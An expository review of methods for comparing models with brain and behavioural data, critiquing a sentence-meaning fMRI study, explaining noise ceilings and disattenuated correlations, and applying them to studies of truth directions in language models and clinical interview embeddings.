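- The role model sorts a sentence's words into eight roles, such as verb, agent (who acts) and patient (who or what the action affects), and compares two sentences role by role. When both sentences have a role, it contributes 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the words filling it. When only one has it, it contributes 0. The verb has the greatest weight.
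- The graph model converts each sentence into a network of concepts and relations, and counts how many pieces two networks share.

Before analysing the data, they predicted that within blocks the role model would beat the transformers, and the transformers would beat the averaged words.

### Results for brains and ratings

Every model correlated positively with the language network over all 5,778 pairs. The correlations for averaged words and transformers differed by only 0.001. The role model's correlation was 0.009 higher than the transformers', and the graph model's was 0.043 higher than the role model's.

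Most of these pairs are easy, because sentences from different blocks have different words and topics. Fodor and colleagues collected similarity ratings from 486 other people. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs within a block averaged 0.484 (standard deviation 0.171), while pairs from different blocks averaged 0.072 (standard deviation 0.071). From these figures, we calculate that about 72% of the variance in the ratings reflects only whether two sentences belong to the same block.

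Within blocks, the models separated in the predicted order:

| Model | Language network | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged words | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Graph model | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Human ratings | about 0 | – |

In the brain data, the gaps between averaged words and transformers and between transformers and the role model were highly significant, but the gap between the role and graph models was not. Averaging the readers' RDMs before computing the correlations gave similar results with larger values, as expected if individual RDMs are noisy.

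Transformers do far better on the human ratings. Over all pairs they scored 0.568, higher than averaged words (0.510) and both structured models. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences directly, its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.838 within blocks, higher than any other model. The role model also relied on GPT-4 to assign the roles. So a transformer can identify who did what to whom, and the negative brain scores concern the distances between sentence vectors. Fodor and colleagues claim only that transformers don't combine syntax and roles into a sentence representation like the brain's, not that they fail to represent them.

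In both datasets, the averaged word vectors and the transformers represented swapped sentences as too similar. Swapped sentences have a clear meaning, unlike many of the shuffled sentences that other studies have used to measure how much word order contributes to predicting brain activity.

### Long sentences and the visual cortex

The brain RDMs also showed a grid-like pattern that the sentence design didn't predict. Two long sentences evoked similar brain responses, whatever they meant. Pairs of short sentences didn't show this effect.

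Controlling for the difference in length can't remove such a pattern. A pair of 30-character sentences and a pair of 80-character sentences each have a length difference of 0, but only the second pair produces similar brain activity. Fodor and colleagues therefore added the length of the shorter sentence as a second control, which is 30 for the first pair and 80 for the second. The six blocks then became visible in the brain RDMs, most clearly in the language network, and the main results stayed qualitatively the same.

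The cause is unclear. Fodor and colleagues suggest that long sentences may require more memory or processing, or that they resemble each other in structure because they all contain similar roles. The second possibility matters for the role model, which scores two sentences as more similar when they have the same roles, even if different words fill them. Some of the model's agreement with the brain could therefore reflect which roles occur instead of which words fill them.

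Visual appearance is another possible confound, since the participants were reading. One reviewer noted that the graph model matched the visual cortex better than it matched any other region. Fodor and colleagues then controlled for the similarities measured in the visual cortex. The four models kept the same order, and the transformers' scores fell more than those of the structured models. In the revised review, the reviewer still considered visual processing a possible confound, because the structured models' scores in other regions fell under this control.

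### Does the brain represent roles?

Fodor and colleagues conclude that the brain is highly sensitive to semantic roles and that transformers represent sentence meaning differently. The near-zero correlation between human ratings and brain activity is the hardest result to reconcile with this conclusion. The ratings were very reliable (0.954 within blocks), so noise in them can't explain the low correlation. If people's own judgments of meaning don't match the brain RDM, it is unclear why a match with the semantic-role model should count as evidence about meaning.

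They reply that the tasks differed. The raters compared sentences side by side and were told to consider both the individual words and the overall idea, while the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time. The correlations give this reply some support. If ratings and brain activity were related only through the words, they should correlate at about −0.204 × 0.437 = −0.09. The actual correlation is about 0, which gives a partial correlation of roughly 0.10 after controlling for averaged words. This estimate is approximate because the brain scores are averages over readers, but it suggests that the ratings and the brain RDM share something beyond word similarity.

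The −0.204 for averaged words is harder to explain. One reviewer wondered whether the design caused it by making sentences with similar words differ in structure, which is possible, as the dog and cat example showed. The researchers did intend swapped sentences to share words but not meaning, and modified ones to share meaning with fewer words in common. But the raters' judgments correlated with the averaged words at +0.437, so they still tended to judge sentences with similar words as similar in meaning. Either the brain gives much less weight to words than the raters did, or something else made sentences with different words produce similar activity. The long-sentence effect could do this if long sentences tend to contain different modifiers. Controlling for that effect gave evidence against this explanation, though a linear control may not remove the whole effect.

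A direct test would compare brain similarity between swapped pairs and other pairs of similar length and word overlap. The same reviewer asked for a separate analysis of each type of pair, since swapped pairs come closest to holding the words constant. Fodor and colleagues declined, arguing that the informative comparisons are between types and that each type has too few pairs. Their argument is reasonable for correlations computed within one type, but the types' averages could still be compared.

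In the first round of reviews for *When word order matters*, a reviewer objected that the words were not fully controlled and asked for minimal pairs. The researchers agreed that most of their pairs weren't minimal. They had wanted more natural sentences and several kinds of change at once. This variety gives them a range of similarities to correlate, but it also means that words, length and roles all vary within a block, so the design reduces the lexical confound without removing it.

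Restricting the analysis to 918 pairs also changes what the score measures. Over all pairs, a correlation mostly measures whether a model separates topics, while within blocks it measures whether the model correctly ranks sentences on the same topic. The within-block distinction is finer and more vulnerable to noise in the scans. A model can separate topics well but rank sentences within a topic badly, so the within-block scores don't contradict earlier reports that transformers match brain activity.

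The 108 sentences also vary little, since they all derive from six base sentences and have one clause in the active voice. The significance tests generalise to new readers of these sentences, but not to new sentences. Fodor and colleagues had planned to resample the stimuli too, but decided against it because the sentences were not a random sample from any larger set. That is true, but six other base sentences might still give a different result. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, tests that did not account for variation between stimuli produced many false positives.

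### Which transformers?

Four of the five transformers date from 2019 to 2022, and all five scores depend on compressing each sentence into a single vector. The results also vary between models and layers. Within blocks, every transformer scored below zero except DefSent, a model trained on dictionary definitions. Scores for Llama 3, a larger model from Meta, were strongly negative in layers 0 and 1, slightly positive and close to the role model's in layers 2 and 3, and moderately negative in later layers.

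One reviewer pointed out that layer 2 of Llama 3 was by far the best model of the brain over all pairs. Fodor and colleagues answered that Llama's early layers mostly reflect sentence length and visual similarity. After they controlled for activity in the visual cortex, the best layer over all pairs was around layer 28, and Llama's scores fell significantly below the role model's. Sentence length and visual similarity may also explain the slightly positive scores of layers 2 and 3 within blocks, so those scores are weak evidence that these layers represent roles as the brain does.

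The structured models depend just as much on such choices. The graph model's brain score was low when the same graphs were compared with a different similarity measure. A second role-based model, which took its roles from the graphs instead of from GPT-4, also did poorly, as did models of syntax alone. Fodor and colleagues accept that each score depends on both the model and its similarity measure. They had made a prediction for the first role-based model in advance, so there is less reason to suspect that they picked it as the best of many variants, but they had made no prediction for the graph model.

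The within-block correlations are small, and their size is hard to judge because the main text reports the reliability of the ratings but no noise ceiling for the brain data. A reviewer asked for an upper bound based on the intended similarity of each type of pair, but the researchers objected that the intended similarities weren't a ground truth about meaning.

The published scores imply a minimum for the ceiling. If we reverse the averaged-word RDM, so that sentences with the most similar words count as the most different, each reader's correlation changes sign and the average becomes 0.204. The best possible model must score at least that much, so the role model's 0.070 is at most about a third of the highest score a model could reach, and noise alone can't explain why it is so low. The role model leaves most of the consistent structure in these brain responses unexplained, but we would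 need an estimate from the readers' own data to know how much structure there is.

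## Noise ceilings for brain and behavioural data

Researchers compare subjects with each other to find out how much consistent structure a set of brain responses contains. The less the subjects' RDMs agree, the lower even a perfect model will score. Nili and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the score we would expect from the unknown true model, given the noise in the data.

### Why the true model scores below 1

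Brain studies usually correlate a model's RDM with each subject's RDM and average the results. Even if all subjects share an underlying RDM and a model predicts it exactly, the measured RDMs will deviate from it because scans are noisy and brains differ. The model has only one RDM for all subjects, so it can't match these deviations.

Standardise each subject's RDM, so that its cells have mean 0 and variance 1, and write it as

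√r × (shared RDM) + √(1 − r) × (deviation),

where the shared RDM and the deviation are standardised too. If the deviations are unrelated to the shared RDM and to each other, two subjects have only the shared part in common, and their RDMs correlate at √r × √r = r. The true model is the shared RDM itself, so it correlates with each subject at √r. When subjects correlate with each other at 0.1, the true model scores 0.32. It does better than one subject's RDM would because only one side of the comparison contains noise.

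### The upper and lower bounds

The standard procedure, from Nili and colleagues, estimates a lower and an upper bound on the noise ceiling. Averaging the correlations between all pairs of subjects and taking the square root would give a single estimate, but it would depend on the assumptions above.

The upper bound is the mean correlation between each subject's RDM and the average of all subjects' standardised RDMs. No other single RDM can score higher on the same data, because a candidate's mean correlation with the subjects depends only on how strongly it correlates with their average RDM. But the average contains some of each subject's noise, which the true model doesn't, so the upper bound overestimates the true model's score.

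The lower bound comes from correlating each subject's RDM with the average of the other subjects' RDMs. Leaving the subject out of the average prevents their own noise from inflating the correlation. However, an average over a limited number of other people is a noisy estimate of the shared RDM, so it predicts the left-out subject less well than the true model would. Schütt and colleagues describe both bounds as scores of a single model in which every distance is a free parameter. The upper bound is the model's score on the subjects used to fit it, and the lower bound is its score on a left-out subject.

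How to average RDMs depends on the statistic used to compare them. Pearson correlation requires standardised RDMs, Spearman requires ranks, and cosine similarity requires RDMs scaled to length 1. Averaging the raw values would give extra weight to subjects with large distances, and the result might not be the best possible RDM. For tau-a, there is no efficient way to find the best RDM. Nili and colleagues search for it step by step, while Schütt and colleagues' toolbox uses the averaged ranks as an approximation.

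Published figures often show the bounds as the edges of a grey band next to the models' scores. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (Xie, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does this for the layers of AlexNet and two regions of the visual cortex.

### A worked example

The bounds follow from r and the number of subjects, N. The average of N standardised RDMs has a variance of (1 + (N − 1)r)/N, because it combines N variances of 1 and N(N − 1) covariances of r, all divided by N². Its covariance with any one subject has the same value. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the average gives

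upper bound = √((1 + (N − 1)r)/N).

A subject's covariance with the average of the other N − 1 subjects is r, and that average has a variance of (1 + (N − 2)r)/(N − 1). Therefore

lower bound = r√(N − 1)/√(1 + (N − 2)r).

With r = 0.1, the true model scores 0.32 however many subjects there are, but the bounds depend heavily on their number:

| Subjects | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
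| 10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

With ten subjects, the covariance between a subject's RDM and the average RDM is 0.19, of which 0.10 comes from the shared RDM and 0.09 from the subject's own noise. With thirty subjects, the noise contributes only 0.03.

If the subjects' RDMs had nothing in common, the lower bound would be about 0, but the upper bound would be 1/√N, or 0.32 for ten subjects. An upper bound well above zero is therefore not evidence of shared structure for a model to explain. Schütt and colleagues advise against comparing models when it is unclear whether the subjects' RDMs agree reliably.

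Readers can also calculate r from a paper's published upper bound, U, and its number of subjects, N, using r = (NU² − 1)/(N − 1). For example, an upper bound of 0.44 from ten subjects implies an r of about 0.1, so the true model would score about 0.32.

These formulas assume that all pairs of subjects correlate equally, that their deviations are independent, and that the RDMs have enough cells for chance correlations to be small. Moderate differences in data quality between subjects make the formulas approximate. Groups of subjects that represent the stimuli differently are a more serious problem, because the ceiling then describes the best compromise between the groups, which may not resemble anyone's representation. No single RDM can exceed the upper bound even if the assumptions fail, but a true model can fall below the lower bound by chance.

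### Scores against an averaged matrix

Some studies average the subjects' RDMs first and correlate the model with the result. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the true model's score rises to

√(Nr/(1 + (N − 1)r)).

With r = 0.1, this is 0.73 for ten subjects and 0.88 for thirty, compared with 0.32 against individuals. Nothing about the model has changed. For Pearson correlations and standardised RDMs, a model's score against the average RDM is exactly its mean score against individuals divided by the upper bound. Averaging therefore multiplies every model's score by the same number and can't change their order. (The correlations in Fodor and colleagues' sentence study roughly doubled with averaging, which would correspond to an upper bound of about 0.5.)

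When a model is compared with data averaged across participants, the noise ceiling should be estimated for that average. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared a large set of models with visual cortex in humans and macaques. They averaged the human data across participants to make them comparable with the macaque data, but showed ceilings based on the variability between participants. Storrs, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2020) acknowledged in *Noise ceiling on the crossvalidated performance of reweighted models of representational dissimilarity* that those ceilings did not show the best possible performance and should not have been included.

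### Reliability and its square root

Behavioural studies often lack a complete RDM for each person, because each rater judges only some of the pairs. Researchers can split the raters at random into two halves, compute an RDM from each half, and correlate the two. The same method works for one person's repeated scans.

Because each half of the data contains fewer measurements, the correlation h between the halves understates the reliability of the full dataset, which is 2h/(1 + h). If h is 0.60, the reliability is 0.75. *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) traces this approach to the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who in 1910 were dealing with noisy scores on mental tests.

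These data have a reliability of 0.75, so the highest correlation a model can reach with them is √0.75, or 0.87. This ceiling is higher than the reliability because reliability is a correlation between two noisy measurements, while a model's predictions can be free of noise. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* warns that reliability gives the share of variance a perfect model could explain, not the highest correlation it could reach. The paper's survey of the literature suggests that the mistaken reading is the most common one.

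This mistake makes models look better than they are. A model that correlates with the data at 0.60 reaches 69% of the correct ceiling, which is 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), but dividing by 0.75 gives 80%. The model explains 48% of the explainable variance (0.36 out of 0.75).

For some behavioural data, the ceiling is so high that noise hardly matters. Fodor and colleagues' similarity ratings are reliable enough to give a ceiling of about 0.98 within blocks, so noise can't explain why even GPT-4 reached only 0.838.

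### One person or many

Splitting one person's data gives a different noise ceiling from comparing people. Suppose that 10% of the variance in each subject's RDM comes from structure that all subjects share, 15% from stable structure specific to that subject, and 75% from measurement noise. The RDMs of two subjects then correlate at 0.10, so the between-subject ceiling is √0.10, or about 0.32. RDMs from two full sets of scans of the same person correlate at 0.25, so the within-subject ceiling is √0.25, or 0.50. A model that captures the shared structure perfectly reaches the between-subject ceiling but only 63% of the within-subject ceiling.

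Which ceiling to use depends on what the model is meant to explain. A language model trained on text by many people has no information about what is peculiar to one reader's brain, so the between-subject ceiling is a fair standard for it. The within-subject ceiling shows how much stable structure is left for a fuller account of that reader to explain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) notes that similarity between brains, which papers often report only in the supplement, is typically below the within-subject ceiling.

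The correlation between two subjects' RDMs is a lower standard than either ceiling. In the example, it is only 0.10, because both RDMs contain noise. A model that scores 0.15 would match a subject better than another subject does, but it would reach less than half of the between-subject ceiling.

### The same cells and the same controls

A noise ceiling applies only to the stimulus pairs used to estimate it. Suppose again that subjects correlate at r = 0.10 over all pairs of sentences, and that 70% of the shared variance reflects only whether two sentences are on the same topic. Among sentences on one topic, the shared variance falls from 0.10 to 0.03, while the unshared variance stays at 0.90. Subjects then correlate at 0.03/0.93, or about 0.03, and the ceiling drops from 0.32 to 0.18. A model's score of 0.15 on these pairs is close to the best possible, but would look mediocre if compared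 with the ceiling for all pairs.

Scores and noise ceilings also depend on which voxels are included. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared audio networks with fMRI recordings of people listening to 165 short sounds. It used only voxels that responded more to sound than to silence and responded consistently enough when the sounds were repeated. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but any score or ceiling from such data describes the selected voxels, not the whole region.

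Structure unrelated to the research question, such as the effect of sentence length in Fodor and colleagues' brain data, can raise the ceiling if all subjects share it. Suppose that subjects share 0.10 of the variance, with 0.06 due to sentence length and 0.04 due to meaning. A perfect model of meaning that is unrelated to length scores √0.04 = 0.20, but the ceiling computed from the subjects is still √0.10 ≈ 0.32. The model therefore falls about a third short of the ceiling even though it captures meaning perfectly.

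The remedy is to remove the nuisance from both the score and the ceiling. The length RDM correlates with each subject's RDM at √0.06, so the partial correlation between two subjects is (0.10 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06) = 0.043. Its square root, 0.21, is the new ceiling, which the perfect model now reaches. Controlling for word overlap requires the same step. Controlling only the scores for wording and keeping the original ceiling makes a partial correlation of 0.15 look like 47% of the maximum, when it is 73%.

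This correction works only for nuisances that researchers have measured. The experiment can add others, because stimuli shown close together in a scan may share noise. If every subject sees the stimuli in the same order, they may show the same false pattern, and the ceiling will include it as signal. Crossvalidated distances and a different order for each subject reduce this risk.

### What reaching the ceiling means

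Schütt and colleagues conclude that the data can't reject a model that reaches the noise ceiling. This doesn't show that the model is correct, and they add that finding its remaining faults would take more data.

Poor data make the ceiling easier to reach. A model whose RDM correlates at 0.75 with the true RDM misses 44% of the true RDM's variance. If subjects' RDMs correlate with each other at r = 0.1, the model scores 0.75 × √0.1 ≈ 0.24. The model would look complete in a study of ten subjects, where the lower bound is 0.22, but not in a study of thirty, where it is 0.28.

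The choice of correlation statistic can also place wrong models within the noise ceiling range. In the simulation by Nili and colleagues, two categorical models scored higher than the true model on Spearman correlation, and all three fell within the range. With tau-a, only the true model fell within it.

A gap below the ceiling is more informative because it shows that subjects share some structure the model lacks. Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling, and improving the measurements if the best one reaches a ceiling far below 1.

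### Models with fitted weights

The bounds described so far assume that each model predicts one fixed RDM. But the brain may not represent a network's features in the same proportions as the network does, so researchers often weight the features or layers and fit the weights to brain data. This can change the scores a great deal. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared image-recognition networks with human inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region, and found that fitting improved the match by 124%. After training and fitting, all the architectures performed equally well.

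Researchers test fitted weights on stimuli they did not use for fitting, so the score depends on far fewer cells of the dissimilarity matrix. With 40 stimuli, Schütt and colleagues' toolbox uses five test sets of 8. Each set contains 28 pairs, so together they cover 140 of the 780 pairs, and the score excludes distances between stimuli in different test sets. Subjects may agree more or less on the 140 pairs than on all 780, so the toolbox also restricts the noise ceiling to the test sets.

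Fitting the weights separately for each subject creates another mismatch, because the upper bound is the highest score for a single RDM used for everyone, whereas the fitted model has a different RDM for each subject. The model can therefore capture stable differences between people and exceed the bound without overfitting. *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* shows that models with fitted weights can exceed classical noise ceilings, and proposes an updated way to compute them.

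The 2014 comparison of models with visual cortex also had this problem, because its best model was a weighted combination of AlexNet's layers and outputs trained to recognise categories. The original paper claimed that this model fully explained the human data. Using a ceiling suited to fitted models, Storrs and colleagues found that it fell below the lower bound, though not by a statistically significant amount. They called the original claim overstated but said that the paper's other claims were unaffected. It is therefore unclear whether the model misses something, since there may have been too few data to detect a real gap.

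Even with a suitable ceiling, flexible fitting makes it harder to tell which model is right. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) argues that the best-fitting model may not be the one that generated the data. It notes that some earlier tests of whether researchers can recover the correct network relied on activity without measurement noise. Schütt and colleagues did add noise, but according to the paper, their tests of fitted models focused on whether the statistical inference was accurate, not how often it found the right model.

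### When no stimulus is repeated

Splitting one person's data requires repeated stimuli, which many experiments lack. For instance, people listening to a long story usually hear it once. The bounds between subjects don't need repeats, because each additional person's data provide another measurement of the shared RDM, but they don't distinguish noise from stable individual differences. Estimating a ceiling from a single subject with no repeats requires further assumptions about the noise.

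Encoding models, which predict responses instead of distances, have a similar limit on their performance. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) describe ways to estimate it in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*.

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) asked whether captions of photographs predict the brain activity of people who saw only the photographs. They used existing recordings from eight people. Each image was meant to be shown three times, but not everyone finished all the sessions, so they kept the 906 images that all eight had seen at least once. They computed the between-subject bounds by correlating each participant's RDM with the average RDM, once with that participant included in the average and once with them left out. This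 calculation needs only one showing per image.

The best captions matched the brain RDMs about as well as vision-model features did, but both remained well below the noise ceilings. Bavaresco and colleagues also had similarity judgments from the same participants, who had arranged 100 of the images on a screen. One combination, captions written by the vision-language model Pixtral and turned into vectors by Qwen3 Embedding, came close to the lower bound of the noise ceiling for these judgments.

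That comparison slightly favours the models. The researchers used whichever layer best matched each participant, so a model's RDM could vary between participants, while the ceiling was calculated for a single RDM across all participants. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the advantage may be small.

### Dividing scores by the ceiling

Bavaresco and colleagues divided their RSA scores by the noise ceilings to compare brain regions. They did not divide their encoding model scores, reasoning that this may conflate data quality with effect size, but the same concern applies to RSA.

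Dividing a model's score by the noise ceiling magnifies errors when the ceiling is low. If a model scores 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.10, the normalised score is 0.5. If the ceiling estimate is off by up to 0.04 in either direction, the correct value could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.83. The same error matters much less for a score of 0.25 under a ceiling of 0.50, where the range is 0.46 to 0.54. Dividing by 0.10 also multiplies any error in the model's score by ten. A region with a ceiling near zero can therefore produce some of the highest normalised scores in a study by chance.

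With few subjects, the result also depends on which bound one divides by. For eight subjects with a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the bounds are 0.21 and 0.46. A score of 0.15 is 72% of the lower bound, 33% of the upper bound, and 47% of the true model's expected score of 0.32. Reporting raw scores with both bounds lets readers see this range, which they can't get from a single percentage.

A normalised correlation must be squared to give the model's explained variance as a share of what the true model would explain. A model at half the ceiling therefore explains a quarter of that variance. All these calculations treat the model's own RDM as free of noise, which is reasonable for one fixed network and a fixed set of sentences, but not when the model's vectors are averages over a limited sample of texts.

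## Noise ceilings when both sides are noisy

A trained network gives the same activations for the same input, but if its vectors are averages over a limited sample of texts, its RDM still varies with the sample. Both sides of the comparison are then noisy, so the ceilings in the previous section are too high.

### What varies in a network's RDM

Researchers can build an RDM several times, changing only one thing each time. The correlation between the repeats is a reliability, and its meaning depends on what they changed.

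| What changes between repeats | What a high correlation shows |
|---|---|
| The sample of sentences for each concept | The RDM doesn't depend much on the particular sentences |
| The wording of the prompt | The result survives a different phrasing |
| The text a model writes, when it picks words at random | One batch of text is much like another |
| The random seed of training | Other networks trained the same way would give a similar RDM |

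The random seed determines, among other things, a network's starting weights. Researchers need to train networks with new seeds to support a claim that learning to predict the next word leads networks to organise sentences in a certain way. They don't need to do this for a claim about Llama 3.1 8B, because it is one particular network.

New sentences give a second measurement of the same RDM only if each row stands for a concept or category. If each row is a single sentence, a new sample produces an RDM with different rows, so the two RDMs have no matching cells to correlate. A bootstrap over stimuli can still estimate how much the score would vary from one sample of sentences to another.

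### The attenuation formula

Let r_A and r_B be the reliabilities of two RDMs. As with subjects in the previous section, write each standardised RDM as √r × (stable part) + √(1 − r) × (noise). If the noise in A is unrelated to the noise in B and to both stable parts, only the stable parts contribute to the correlation:

expected correlation = ρ × √(r_A × r_B).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two stable parts. Even if these are identical (ρ = 1), the measured RDMs correlate at only √(r_A × r_B) on average. With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, the ceiling is √0.72, or about 0.85. If one RDM has no noise, its reliability is 1 and the ceiling is the square root of the other's reliability, as before.

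Dividing an observed correlation by √(r_A × r_B) gives an estimate of ρ, known as the corrected or disattenuated correlation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.68 with a ceiling of 0.85 gives a corrected correlation of 0.80. *A standard for test reliability in group research* notes that raising a reliability beyond 0.80 has only a limited effect. An increase from 0.80 to 1 raises the expected correlation by 12%, while an increase from 0.20 to 0.40 raises it by 41%.

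The Spearman-Brown formula, which the previous section used for split halves, works for any amount of data. Averaging k independent measurements keeps the stable part and divides the noise variance by k, so the reliability rises from r to

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With k = 2, the formula is the split-half correction. Suppose a researcher has ten passages per emotion, and RDMs from two sets of five correlate at 0.50. The RDM from all ten passages then has a reliability of 0.67, and an RDM from thirty passages per emotion would have a reliability of 0.86. The formula is exact for averaged RDMs and approximate when researchers average the vectors before computing distances.

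### Corrected values above 1

Chance alone can push a correlation corrected for noise above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* describes a simulation based on tasks in which people suppress an automatic response. The true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

Errors in the reliabilities add to this instability. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives an example with 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.6 and two reliabilities of 0.5, which yield a corrected correlation of 1.2. The standard 95% confidence interval, truncated at 1, runs from 0.95 to 1, but it treats the reliabilities as known. Moss's interval accounts for uncertainty in the reliabilities and starts at 0.84. Both intervals are for test scores from independent people.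 The cells of an RDM depend on each other, so researchers would have to resample stimuli instead.

If chance is an unlikely explanation, a value above 1 means an assumption has failed. Shared noise is the most commonly suspected cause. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* points out that Spearman's formula holds for uncorrelated errors, and that measurement error can raise a correlation as well as lower it. Two models that read the same sentences will often make the same errors. If the passages about fear happen to mention dogs, the representation of "afraid" moves toward dogs in both models.

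If the noise in the two RDMs correlates at c, the expected correlation becomes

ρ√(r_A × r_B) + c√((1 − r_A)(1 − r_B)).

With reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, a true correlation of ρ = 1 and a noise correlation of c = 0.5, the expected correlation between the two RDMs is 0.85 + 0.07 = 0.92. Dividing by 0.85 gives a corrected value of 1.08, which is impossible for a true correlation. With ρ = 0.9, the corrected value would be 0.98, which is also too high but is still a possible correlation. A corrected value below 1 therefore does not prove that the noise is independent. It is safer to build the two RDMs from different samples of sentences.

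### Truth directions in fourteen models

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a July preprint by a single independent researcher, applied these corrections to language models. It tested whether 14 models from six families, each with up to about 3 billion parameters, arrange different kinds of facts in the same way.

Vicidomini used pairs of sentences that differ only in the answer, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The comparison between models used 33 categories of 60 pairs each from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. The categories included people's mother tongues and the continents places belong to. For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the hidden state for the false sentence from the one for the true sentence, then took the direction along which these differences were largest as the category's truth axis. The cosines between the 33 axes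 form a table with 528 distinct cells, which serves as an RDM.

The method finds an axis without determining which end is "true", and reversing an axis changes the sign of every cosine in its row. In earlier work with eight categories, Vicidomini oriented each axis separately. In three of six repeats with new samples, two or three axes flipped, and the new table correlated negatively with the original. The final version sets all the signs together, using the main pattern in the table.

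Vicidomini measured each model's reliability by building four tables from different random samples of sentences and averaging the correlations between them. With all 33 categories, reliability ranged from 0.59 to 0.87. Many of these small models haven't learned the facts in some categories, and the axes for those categories are mostly noise. Vicidomini then kept only categories whose axis separated true from false statements with an AUC above 0.6. The AUC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher on the axis than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. With this filter, reliability ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. OLMo-2-1B kept only 13 categories, and its reliability rose from 0.59 to 0.91.

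Vicidomini mainly compared models using tables from different samples, so that the models wouldn't share noise. In the one pair where Vicidomini measured the effect, using the same sample for both models raised their agreement by 0.035. The paper doesn't report how many sentences the different samples had in common by chance, so some shared noise may remain.

All 91 pairs of models correlated positively, all but one significantly. After correction for noise, the correlations averaged 0.798 and ranged from 0.49 to 0.98. The reliabilities imply a typical ceiling of about 0.87, so the uncorrected mean must have been about 0.7. The corrected mean is still well below 1, which suggests that the models differ in ways that noisy sampling can't explain. They share about 64% of the stable variance (0.798 squared).

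The correction is approximate, because each model's reliability seems to be calculated from its own set of categories, while two models can be compared only on categories in both sets. Gemma-2-2B's reliability is based on about 27 categories, but a comparison with OLMo can use at most about 13.

Models from the same family agreed at 0.861 on average, and models from different families at 0.786. Vicidomini puts this difference at 3.8 standard errors. Each model appears in 13 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a standard error that ignores this is too small. Ten of the 15 same-family pairs are between Qwen 2.5 models. Shared teacher models don't seem to explain the overall agreement. Gemma-2-2B and both Llama 3.2 models learned from a larger model's outputs, and OLMo-2 and TinyLlama didn't, but OLMo-2 and TinyLlama agreed more with the other models.

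### What the full stop controls for

Vicidomini added a full stop after each answer and read the hidden state there. The full stop is the same token in every sentence, like "chased" in the dog and cat sentences, so it doesn't itself reveal the answer. Without the full stop, the last token belongs to the answer, and the difference between the two hidden states also includes the difference between two words, such as "star" and "planet".

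Vicidomini tested six models with and without the full stop. Without it, the truth axis had an average AUC of 0.534 in the stored token vectors, where it should be 0.5 because the model hasn't processed anything yet. The effect on later layers was larger. A linear probe using all dimensions beat the single axis by an average of 0.094 with the full stop but only 0.016 without it, so it would have looked as if a single direction held nearly everything the models encode about truth. Vicidomini attributes this to the answer word.

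An axis fitted to all categories together also pointed in a very different direction without the full stop, with a cosine of only 0.474 between the two versions. The tables of cosines between categories still correlated at 0.775, and Vicidomini concludes that the arrangement doesn't depend on this choice. The reliabilities support that reading, since 0.775 is within the range that new samples of sentences produce on their own. (Jeong's comparison of extraction protocols for emotions had no repeats of this kind to judge by.)

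Vicidomini also argues that the models' agreement doesn't come from shared words, because it is absent at the start of the network, where all 528 cosines between the stored token vectors equal 1. But they equal 1 because the full stop's stored vector is the same in every sentence. The differences between true and false sentences are therefore all zero, and the software presumably returns the same default direction for every category. The cosines would equal 1 even if the later agreement came entirely from shared words.

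The check at the second block of layers has a similar weakness. Agreement between models averaged 0.027 over 55 of the 91 pairs, but tables from the same model correlated at only −0.04 to 0.12 at that depth, so the ceiling was close to zero. The check shows that no stable arrangement exists at the full stop that early, but it can't show where the arrangement in later layers comes from.

Shared answer words remain a possible source of the arrangement. Mother tongue, languages spoken and official language are separate categories whose answers are all names of languages, and later layers can copy the answer into the hidden state of the full stop. Finding the axis doesn't require truth labels, so the axes for these categories may partly separate one language name from another. These axes would then resemble each other in every model. The low AUC of 0.534 suggests that the answer words alone reveal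 little about truth, but they could still shape the arrangement. A lexical baseline built from static embeddings of the answers would test this.

### Interviews and questionnaires

In *COMPASS 2.0*, an October 2026 preprint, Lin combined a noise ceiling with a control for wording. Lin used clinical interviews with 275 people who had also completed an 8-item questionnaire on depression and a 17-item one on post-traumatic stress. An embedding model turned each stretch of speech and each item into a vector, and the cosine between the two vectors was the speech's score on that item. Lin averaged each person's scores on each item, then correlated every pair of items across people to get an RDM with 300 distinct cells. The participants' answers gave a second RDM, and the similarity of the item texts gave a third.

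In the first sample, of 189 people, the speech RDM correlated at 0.43 with self-report and 0.74 with item wording. Noise in the self-reports might have caused part of this gap. Splitting the participants into random halves and applying the Spearman-Brown correction gave a reliability of 0.95 for the speech RDM and 0.68 for self-report. The ceiling for their correlation is therefore 0.80, and the observed 0.43 is 0.53 of that ceiling. The item texts have no sampling noise, so correction hardly changes the agreement with wording, which Lin gives as 0.75 of its ceiling. The gap is smaller after correction but remains, so noise explains only part of it.

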